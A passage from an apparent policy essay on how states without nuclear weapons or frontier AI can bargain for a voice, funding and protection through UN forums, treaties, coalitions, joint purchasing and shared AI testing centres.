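Projects in Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti were ready for approval in July, but the board put off the decision until a December meeting in Manila. It had barely begun to review the 176 requests, almost 100 of which had arrived on the last day. As Dawn explains, the four projects would have used about 30% of the $250 million then available, and some members did not want to commit so much before seeing the other requests.

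Floods in Nepal in August 2026 tested whether the fund could move faster. They killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. The board called its first extraordinary meeting and set aside $20 million on 22 October, less than 0.5% of the government's estimate for reconstruction, but Nepal still had to submit a proposal. The European Union's representative insisted that the decision was not a precedent, and Pakistan's representative objected to rich countries limiting what the board could learn from it. The fund's co-chair, Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez, told AFP that it was "not an emergency response fund."

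At the COP31 climate talks in Turkey, which ended on 22 November, countries still disagreed about whether rich countries owe this money. In *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, Hong (2026) reports that the least developed countries wanted the text to call on developed countries for substantial, predictable grants. The Arab Group wanted it to cite an earlier decision that urges developed countries to contribute, without obliging them to, and describes contributions from developing countries as voluntary. The adopted text included neither proposal and dropped a milder line about adequate and predictable resources.

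The pledges do not closely follow any of the three payment rules. One of the largest, $100 million, came from the United Arab Emirates, which is not on the convention's list of industrial countries. The United States pledged $17.5 million in 2023, about 2% of the $822 million total. If countries had divided the total according to past emissions, the US share would have been about $205 million.

Courts might eventually require states to make some of the payments that are now voluntary. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that a state breaching its climate obligations may have to pay full reparation if the injured state can show that the breach caused the damage. The opinion is not binding. Proving that a breach caused a particular flood would be difficult, and proving the link for a risk that has not yet caused any damage would be even harder.

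### A global fund for AI

Payments into the proposed global AI fund would be voluntary. A UN advisory body recommended such a fund in 2024, and member states then asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). His report, United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, followed in July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, its aim is to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity".

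In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global AI fund to support skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (News, 2026, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*), which is true of the very largest companies. In July, General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock said the fund would have to wait for the session starting in September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

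The proposal treats AI mainly as an opportunity that poorer countries might miss. Training and computing power could help a government test models or repair its software, but nobody would be charged for having created a danger. If governments wanted to divide the $3 billion, each one's share would depend heavily on the rule they chose. The table compares the location of the world's AI compute in 2025 with current shares of the UN budget.

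| Rule ($ million) | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location of compute (75%, 15%, 10%) | 2,250 | 450 | 300 |
| By UN budget share (22%, 20%, 58%) | 660 | 600 | 1,740 |

The United States is in Ardia's position and would save almost $1.6 billion under the UN scale. China would do slightly better if countries paid according to compute, and would save even more if they paid according to who owns the machines. Rich countries without frontier AI, such as Germany and Japan, are in Corvia's position. They might support a voluntary fund partly because any compulsory one would probably follow the UN scale.

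### Objections from those who would pay

Nuclear-armed states argue that deterrence has prevented war between the great powers since 1945, so their weapons have protected other countries as well as endangering them. To take invented figures, suppose nuclear weapons lower the yearly chance of a conventional world war that would kill 50 million people from 2% to 1%. That saves an average of 500,000 lives a year. If the weapons also create a 0.1% yearly chance of a nuclear war that would kill two billion, they cause an average of two million deaths a year. If that chance is only 0.02%, they cause 400,000, which is fewer than the number of lives they save. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to settle the argument.

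Nuclear-armed states may still owe something even if deterrence saves lives overall. Germany and Japan have asked for American protection, so one could fairly ask them to contribute, but Kenya has not asked for it. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that you can't give people benefits they never asked for and then demand payment. A nuclear-armed state does something similar when it deducts the value of unrequested protection from what it owes. It could also keep its weapons and still pay for other countries' grain stores.

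AI developers can argue that the benefits of their models will spread, and that a charge would delay new medicines for the people the fund is meant to help. The first argument is weaker, because customers already pay for many of the benefits, while nobody pays for the danger to people who aren't customers. The second is stronger, because a charge on all compute would fall on medical research too. It would be better to charge only for the largest general-purpose training runs. Developers could also contribute more as their revenue grew, so they would pay little if the promised benefits never came.

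Some writers on existential risk think that preventing extinction matters so much that fairness between countries should come second. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites Nick Bostrom's calculation that, if there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point saves 10³² lives on average. By this reasoning, that reduction would be worth more than any ordinary good, including saving a billion people now.

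Cremer and Kemp reply that such sums fail when the probabilities are tiny and uncertain. They compare them to a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days for his wallet. If the man followed the arithmetic strictly, he would hand it over. They also point out that the sum only works for someone who counts possible future people the same as living ones, and many people don't.

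One can accept Bostrom's priority and still care who pays. If improving security at American data centres is the best way to prevent extinction, the money should go there rather than to Malawi, but Malawi need not provide it. A real conflict arises when a fund has to choose between a small cut in extinction risk and food stores that would save many lives in a lesser catastrophe. Its members must then decide how much weight to give each, which is partly a question of values.

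### Who decides which risks are worth taking

Cremer and Kemp want far more people to take part in such decisions. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. Its supporters hope that humans will develop into something better, want as many happy lives as possible, and give enormous weight to the distant future. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include a world that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress, which most people would probably find strange.

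Such values affect policy. Someone who sees slow progress as a catastrophe will tend to favour building advanced AI carefully, while others might prefer not to build it. According to Cremer and Kemp, the people who hold these views work mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from billionaires. Cremer and Kemp say these scholars' ideas have already reached the British government and a report by the UN Secretary-General, even though the scholars don't make the decisions themselves.

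They also fear that leaders will use the threat of extinction to take emergency powers. The danger of a sudden nuclear attack helped justify giving the American president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study they cite found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and governments that were already failing may have been quicker to use such powers.

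A popular decision can still be a bad one. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct. Voters may know little about warning systems or model safeguards, and future generations can't vote at all. A national vote also excludes people abroad, so Americans could democratically decide to expose Kenyans to a risk. These objections count more against asking the public for technical judgements than against asking which risks are acceptable. Specialists could estimate how likely an accident is, and a wider group could decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

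A worldwide vote would also be of limited help to states without control. In 2021, organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people by lottery from around the world. If governments gave a similar body of 1,000 people the power to decide on nuclear risk, almost half its members would come from the nine nuclear-armed states, because India and China are so populous. Kenya would have about seven members. To protect smaller countries, the body would need another rule, such as requiring decisions to win a majority of countries as well as a majority of members.

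## Choosing a forum and building a coalition

No worldwide assembly has the power to decide which risks are acceptable, so states that want a say, or money, have to take their demands to existing intergovernmental forums. The nuclear-armed states and the leading AI states can usually block what they dislike in the forums they take part in, and when they can't block a decision, they often stay away or ignore it.

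| Forum | Who may join | Do technology-holding states take part? | Do decisions bind? | Can one state block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 members, ten of them elected for two years | The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain, always | Yes, on all UN members, if the Council so decides | Yes, any of the five permanent members |
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | All of them | No, apart from internal matters such as the budget | No |
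| NPT review conferences | The treaty's 191 parties | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Politically, not legally | Yes, in practice |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Its 128 parties | All except North Korea | New protocols bind the states that ratify them | Yes |
| TPNW meetings | Any state that joins the treaty | No nuclear-armed state | Only on parties | Generally no |
| Talks between great powers | Whoever the powers invite | Yes | Only if they sign a treaty | Yes |
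| Coalitions of middle powers | States that share the aim | Rarely | Only if they make a treaty | No, but members can leave |

None of these forums lets outsiders bind the technology-holding states against their will. None gives AI companies a vote either.

### What the Security Council can do

The Security Council can make law for every country when its five permanent members agree. In 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The resolution did not restrict the five members' arsenals. A rule about the alert status of their missiles would need the consent of all five, so outsiders can use the Council to voice their concerns but shouldn't count on it to restrain its permanent members.

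At the Council's session on AI in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to work together. The Straits Times reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the session that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also wanted them to help write the standards they would have to follow. In the wider UN debate that month, Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and displace workers.

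According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility" to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view would help some major powers keep their superiority through monopoly.

China's position sounds much closer to what developing countries want, but it votes more cautiously. China abstained in December 2025 when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. A country that relied on Beijing to argue for limits might end up with limits that did not cover China's own forces.

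Developing countries don't all ask for the same thing. When the UN General Assembly created its AI panel and Global Dialogue in 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It asked for "robust capacity-building" and meaningful participation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. These are demands for access to AI, and governments could win them all without making any model safer. India, by contrast, wants nuclear-armed states to take weapons off high alert. A coalition for access and a coalition for restraint would overlap, but some countries would join only one.

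### The vote on AI in nuclear command

The clearest demand for restraint is General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its leading sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). Kazakhstan and Kiribati are former nuclear test sites.

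In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), members made three requests:

- They demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems.
- They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to report on them voluntarily.
- They called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament forums.

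Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the other three as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the text, but Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it.

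This is odd, because several of them had already promised much of what the Assembly demanded. The resolution quotes the 2024 promise by China and the United States, and a similar one by France and Britain. In October 2026, the Indian delegate Manish Tewari told a UN disarmament debate that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

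The wording is probably part of the explanation. The United States and China promised human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", whereas the resolution covers the whole command system, including its communications. A general could accept that promise and still want software to route messages without human approval. The resolution also calls on governments to publish how they maintain human control, and they may prefer to keep this secret.

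The other part is dislike of the UN making rules at all. The Assembly adopted a second resolution the same day, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5. The United States opposed this resolution, though it had voted for a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation as fearing "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", an objection that no redrafting would meet.

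A redraft could still win over some of the others. Either China or the United States would find it awkward to oppose a one-sentence resolution that repeated their promise word for word. But that resolution would omit the request for published policies, the part most useful to a country that wants to check whether the promise is being kept. The sponsors could propose both a short text that nuclear-armed states could support and a detailed one, and governments that accepted only the short text could explain why. The Assembly had already put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

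### How a Russian draft divided the Assembly

In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57. Much of the text was close to what developing countries had asked for. It supported the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue, called for wider access to the technology, and opposed its monopolisation by a few companies and countries. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru (2026), relaying the Russian agency TASS.

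Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), like other Russian outlets, gives 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183 votes, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms. But EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution, so it may have copied the number by mistake. The draft passed either way, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

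The opponents' stated reasons had little to do with whether poorer countries should have AI. EconoTimes reports these:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on the substance had begun.
- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
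- Britain said that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, called such reasons pretexts for delay, and some may have been. But the Assembly had created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus only 15 months earlier, and 140 countries had supported a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in 2024, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Many governments that could support those texts would not support a similar one from Russia, which had been at war with Ukraine since 2022.

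Russia's record also made it a doubtful champion. It had joined the United States in voting against all three of the Assembly's 2025 resolutions on AI and weapons, which covered nuclear command, military AI and autonomous weapons. Russia's draft on fair access explicitly left out military uses.

Such a split hurts countries like Zambia, which abstained because the draft secured no money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the two bodies' existing mandates. Both wanted something practical but had to choose sides in a quarrel between Russia and the West. A coalition could lower this risk by choosing sponsors from several blocs, as the group behind resolution 80/23 did. That group still lost the votes of the nuclear-armed states, but it won 39 more votes than Russia did.

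### When every state has to agree

The NPT's review conferences work by consensus, and the last three have failed. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 only Russia objected, over wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops had occupied. The 2026 conference ended in May after four weeks without consensus. Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) attributes the failure to "deep and irreconcilable differences among several member states", and reports that the next review cycle ends in 2031.

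With so many parties, consensus can fail even if almost everyone is reasonable. If each of the 191 parties independently had a 0.5% chance of blocking the final text, the chance that nobody blocked it would be 0.995¹⁹¹, or about 38%. This is a simplification, because real objections come mostly from a few powerful or quarrelling states.

The one advantage of consensus is that the nuclear-weapon states have to agree to any outcome. At the 2000 review they accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They haven't carried it out, so even a successful conference may produce only a better-worded promise for other states to cite.

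The talks on autonomous weapons show the difference a voting rule makes. In December 2025, 164 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution that looked ahead to negotiations. In November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to try to agree on a mandate, but any one of them could block it. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The parties agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding.

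When a few states block consensus in one forum, the majority can sometimes adopt the agreement in another. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. This works best when the blockers aren't the states whose behaviour matters most. Nearly 100 countries could write their own treaty on autonomous weapons now, but probably without the United States and Russia.

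The majority can also keep passing resolutions. In October 2026 an Assembly committee adopted a Japanese resolution calling on nuclear-weapon states to meet their obligations on disarmament talks, by 150 votes to 7 with 25 abstentions. According to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), it was the 33rd year in a row that such a resolution had passed. Repeating the vote keeps the demand alive, but after so many years the vote itself can't be expected to change much.

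### Treaties that the powerful do not join

Supporters of the TPNW chose to make a treaty without the nuclear-armed states, hoping it would change what those states consider acceptable. At its first review conference, which ended in December 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 signatories that had not ratified it. A further 46 countries attended as observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. WPXI reports that the parties called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, warned about AI in command and early-warning systems, and declared it "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine.

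Nearly 150 countries attended, but the treaty is gaining parties more slowly than before. It had 74 in October 2025, one more than about 14 months earlier.

Some such treaties change the behaviour of states outside them, and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is the best example. Canada and a group of mostly small and middle powers negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where consensus had produced only weak limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, the trade in these mines almost disappeared, and recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. In 2014 the United States adopted a policy of not using the mines outside the Korean peninsula.

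The treaty did not cause all of this. The United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and casualties fell partly because some wars ended. The treaty's influence has also proved reversible. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia moved to leave the treaty. Still, the United States mostly followed the treaty for about 15 years without signing it.

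The Moon Agreement of 1979 has failed. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international system to share the benefits of mining them. Fewer than 20 states have joined, and none of them has launched its own astronauts. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they extract in space. Several parties to the agreement have since signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which accept such extraction.

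Armies could replace landmines fairly easily, and photographs of injured children made it embarrassing to use them. Under the Moon Agreement, spacefaring states would have had to give up a possible fortune, and their refusal caused no visible suffering. Nuclear weapons carry a stigma like that of landmines, but the states that own them value them far more. Usable stockpiles are still growing, which suggests that this value outweighs the stigma. They might have grown faster without the TPNW, but there is no good way to tell.

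For frontier AI, the comparison depends on what a treaty forbids. Developers could accept a ban on a marginal and ugly use, such as sexualising pictures of children, and some would welcome it. A treaty that required them to stop building more capable models, but was signed only by countries that build none, would have as little effect as the Moon Agreement, which no major space power has ratified.

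### Talks between great powers, and groups in the middle

Great powers sometimes reach agreements that protect everyone else. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators meeting in Moscow took less than two weeks to finish the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. Outsiders had no seat at the talks, but they had helped create pressure for a ban. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing in 1954, a month after the American Bravo test. The treaty allowed underground tests, which suited the three powers, but it still greatly reduced everyone's exposure to fallout.

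Talks of this kind are under way on AI. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reports discussions between China, Russia and the United States about human control of nuclear weapons, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. It also says the five recognised nuclear-weapon states consult each other privately on AI and strategic stability. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and nobody has announced an agreement. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing have also discussed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

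A third country would benefit if such an alert system prevented a war, but it might never learn of an incident that affected its own hospitals. It could ask the two governments to pass on any warning about systems in other countries. This would take little effort, and they could agree to it without admitting anyone else to their talks.

Middle powers can supply ideas and a meeting place. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research in Geneva set up a centre on AI and security in the summer of 2026, with money from all five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In October it announced a forum on military AI that would include companies. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, and its planned guidelines for industry are voluntary. But the United States and Russia are helping to fund the centre even though both voted against the Assembly's resolutions. They seem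 more willing to talk where nobody can outvote them.

### What bargaining power outsiders have

A threat works when carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the country making it, and the other side can't easily find an alternative. By that standard, states without control have less bargaining power than you would expect from how many there are, but more than they usually use.

The non-nuclear states gave away their best vote in 1995. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties had to decide how long to extend it. The non-nuclear states held that majority, and they agreed to extend the treaty permanently in a package that included a promise of a test-ban treaty by 1996 and support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone doesn't exist.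 If the parties had chosen ten-year renewals, the nuclear-weapon states would have had to ask for an extension again in 2005, 2015 and 2025. Such renewals would have had a real drawback, because a treaty that might lapse gives every country a reason to keep its options open. But a government that grants an AI company a licence or a data-centre site today has no comparable reason to grant it permanently.

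Governments with a large market can impose conditions on companies that want to stay in it, as the European Union does through its AI Act. Malawi can't, because its market is so small that a developer would lose very little by leaving. African countries could try to act together, but each would be tempted to offer weaker rules to attract investment. A coalition is most likely to hold together on rules that cost companies little, such as reporting incidents within 48 hours.

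A mineral gives a country power over AI only if chip or data-centre builders need it and have no other supplier. Few materials produced outside China meet both conditions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, mines more than 70% of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price roughly doubled over the year. But most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, and China refines most of it, so Congo could hurt carmakers much more than it could delay an AI model.

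**Energy and sites.** Data centres need land, cooling and a lot of electricity, so countries with cheap power can bargain over them. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates used this position to get advanced chips, but not safeguards, when it agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Other hosts could ask for both chips and safeguards, including a right to inspect and advance notice of dangerous tests. They would have the most leverage before construction starts, while they can still choose a rival company, and again when the company wants to expand.

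A country that refuses to host a site can lose an ally's protection. New Zealand's government barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports in 1984, and the United States suspended its defence commitment to the country two years later. New Zealand kept the ban, but a poorer or more exposed country might not have been able to.

**Nuclear-weapon-free zones.** Five regional treaties keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Nuclear-weapon states can support these zones by promising not to use nuclear weapons against the members, a more limited commitment than joining the TPNW. All five nuclear-weapon states have made that promise to Latin America and the Caribbean, but the United States hasn't ratified the equivalent protocols for the other four zones. A zone can keep missiles out of a region and make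 it a less likely target, but it can't protect the region from the soot of a nuclear war on another continent.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court told France to avoid causing fallout on their territory while the case went on. France ignored the order, but in 1974 it announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and the court held that the announcement was legally binding. Protest and the move to underground testing also contributed, so the case probably hastened a change that was coming anyway.

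In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the other six had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three on the ground that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. They split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. An advisory opinion avoids the jurisdiction problem, since the UN General Assembly can request one by majority vote. It did so on nuclear weapons in 1994, and the judges replied in 1996 that states must pursue disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion, but they set no deadline.

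**Joint purchasing.** Countries in the Americas have bought vaccines together since 1979 through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization, and each pays the same price for a given vaccine. Governments could buy AI services the same way. If 30 of them each planned to spend $20 million, a joint contract would be worth $600 million, enough for a supplier to accept terms that it would refuse one small ministry. The terms could include notice before the supplier withdraws a model and tests in the buyers' languages. Joint purchasing seems the most promising of these options for small countries, because they need the services anyway and can start without a great power's permission. However, buyers who need the same few suppliers can't credibly threaten to walk away from all of them.

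### One negotiation or several

A coalition with a little bargaining power on several subjects might want to cover them all in one negotiation, because states can then trade concessions. The numbers in this invented example are the amounts each side would gain or lose.

| Agreement | States without control | Nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|
| The nuclear-armed state publishes tests of human control | +5 | −2 |
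| The others guarantee supplies of a mineral | −1 | +4 |
| Both together | +4 | +2 |

Each side would reject one of the two agreements if it were offered alone, but both gain from accepting them together. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea came from this kind of bargaining. Coastal states got wider economic zones, naval powers kept passage through straits, and poorer countries got a share in deep-sea mining. The conference took nine years, and the United States refused to join because of the mining rules, so it stayed out of the rest of the package too.

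When nothing counts until every subject is settled, each added subject makes a negotiation more likely to fail. If four subjects each have an independent 80% chance of agreement, the chance of settling all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If negotiators handle them separately, each subject still has an 80% chance, and at least one agreement is almost certain. Combining subjects in a package is therefore worth the risk mainly when they would fail if negotiated separately.

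In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes surveyed the international rules for eight catastrophic hazards and two underlying drivers. They found clusters of rules on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and biological and chemical weapons, though they often doubted that the rules worked. They found mostly gaps for catastrophic uses of AI, solar geoengineering, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The UN has since set up a panel and a Dialogue on AI, but neither can make rules.

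The survey is evidence against trying to cover every risk in a single negotiation. Reopening existing treaties to add AI could undo what the parties have already agreed. The remaining gaps also require different measures, such as a plan and rockets for asteroid defence and rules for private companies for frontier AI models.

But separate forums leave gaps. The UN's AI panel cannot study military uses, and the NPT's reviews leave out India, Israel and Pakistan, so neither fully covers AI in nuclear command. Kemp and Rhodes recommend seeking measures that address several risks at once. They also suggest a coordinating body within the UN system for cases where action on one risk could worsen another. For example, AI surveillance meant to stop a pandemic could expose hidden missiles.

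Separate talks with a few fixed links would keep most of the benefit. The AI panel could send its findings on model reliability to the disarmament committees, which would apply them to warning systems. A coalition could also trade across forums without merging them, by keeping the same core members in each and timing its concessions. Mexico, for example, helped to lead resolution 80/23 and voted for the Russian draft with conditions attached. If Mexico and the other sponsors agreed in advance on what they wanted in return for such votes, a country that needed their support on civilian AI would have to discuss nuclear command with them first. This requires staff in New York, Geneva and Vienna who talk to one another, which may be the hardest part for Kiribati, a country of about 130,000 people.

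## Sharing knowledge, technology and protection

A coalition with some bargaining power still has to decide what to ask for. A state that doesn't control a dangerous technology might want independent knowledge of the danger, use of the technology, or protection from it. Diplomats often call all of these benefit sharing, which means giving such states a share of a technology's products, income or protective uses. Some of these benefits are much more dangerous to share than others.

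A health ministry needs to know whether a new AI model could help someone engineer a virus, but it doesn't need the exact questions that got the model to help, which would be useful mainly to an attacker. Access to the model could speed up both the country's medical research and a terrorist's work. A vaccine is much safer to share, because nobody can start an outbreak with it. Some protective tools can also be used to cause harm, though. For example, software that finds flaws in a bank's own payment system can also find them in another bank's.

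### What the UN's AI panel can learn

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI, limits the panel to reviewing existing research and publishing one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The UN's panel on nuclear war can also commission new studies.

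The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote in August 2025. AP reports that the following February it approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. António Guterres had chosen the experts, who serve for three years, from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. They include two American professors, despite Washington's opposition.

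The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel can't dictate anything, so her objection applies better to rules that governments might later use its findings to justify. She also complained that the panel's selection was not transparent.

At the United Nations briefing that launched the preliminary report in July 2026, reporters asked several times why the panel had made no recommendations, such as creating an international body to test models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, replied that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to present evidence. That is a reasonable choice for a panel that needs both the American and Chinese governments to read its work, but it leaves the difficult decisions to the Global Dialogue, where governments can discuss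 them for years without deciding.

The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, pointed to a more serious limit, which government experts also face: developers choose what outsiders see. The panel can read published research, study open models and examine publicly known incidents, but it can't see unreleased models, records of attempted misuse, or accidents that companies kept quiet.

Even experts can't make up for missing results. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests and its model fails four, a failure rate of 20%. If the developer publishes only 15 results, including one failure, outsiders will calculate a rate of 7%. They may suspect that results are missing, but they can't work out what those results are.

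The panel wrote its report in about six weeks, and its 40 members had to agree on the text. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A report written by consensus is hard to dismiss as alarmist, but it may leave out warnings that only some members believe.

In a parallel review, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio (2026) led more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If the two reviews agree, that is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share a leader and draw on much of the same published research. Governments would probably learn more from an independent test of one unreleased model than from a third review.

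Ressa wants to give official statisticians and independent evaluators access that protects users' privacy. Kenya's statistics office, for example, could then learn which industries use a model and how often, without reading anyone's conversations.

### A shared testing centre or regional institutes

Governments already share data on nuclear tests widely. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty to take effect runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. It sends the same data to every member state, so a small country's own scientists can check a great power's claims. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

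Sharing seismic data on nuclear tests works because instruments in other countries can detect an explosion whether or not the tester cooperates, and because knowing about an explosion doesn't help anyone build a bomb. An AI model on a company's servers gives off no such signal, so evaluators can learn what it can do only if the developer grants them access voluntarily or the law requires it to.

Many governments could jointly pay for a single testing centre. Developers would let the centre's staff question models on the companies' own servers, perhaps with safeguards switched off, but would not hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The centre would negotiate with each developer once and keep its dangerous test questions in one secure place. If it employed 100 specialists at a full cost of $300,000 each per year, it would cost $30 million a year, or $600,000 for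 each of 50 members. The main drawback is that the host government might influence the centre or restrict who can work there.

Regional institutes would know more about local conditions. An East African institute could test whether a model gives safe medical advice in Swahili, or whether it helps people commit the mobile-money scams common there. But five institutes with 100 specialists each would cost five times as much as one, and each would have to persuade developers to give it access to their models.

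Some of this work has begun. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States promoted an international network of AI safety institutes that tests models jointly. The network started in November 2024 with ten members, and Kenya was the only one from Africa. A joint test in 2025 covered ten languages, including Swahili. China is not in any such network with the United States and has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. An institute that joins one side's network may find it harder to access the other side's models.

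A regional body can be effective if it has a firm right of entry. Brazil and Argentina, which once suspected each other of seeking nuclear weapons, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants. Neither needed a great power's permission, because each owned its plants. Kenya and Tanzania could make the same agreement about AI, but they have no frontier models to inspect. A shared centre is therefore a better place to test for dangerous capabilities, while regional institutes are better at testing how released models work in their own languages and systems.

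### What the NPT's promise of peaceful technology delivered

The NPT contains the most important promise so far to share a dangerous technology. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Much of this help goes through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects civilian nuclear sites.

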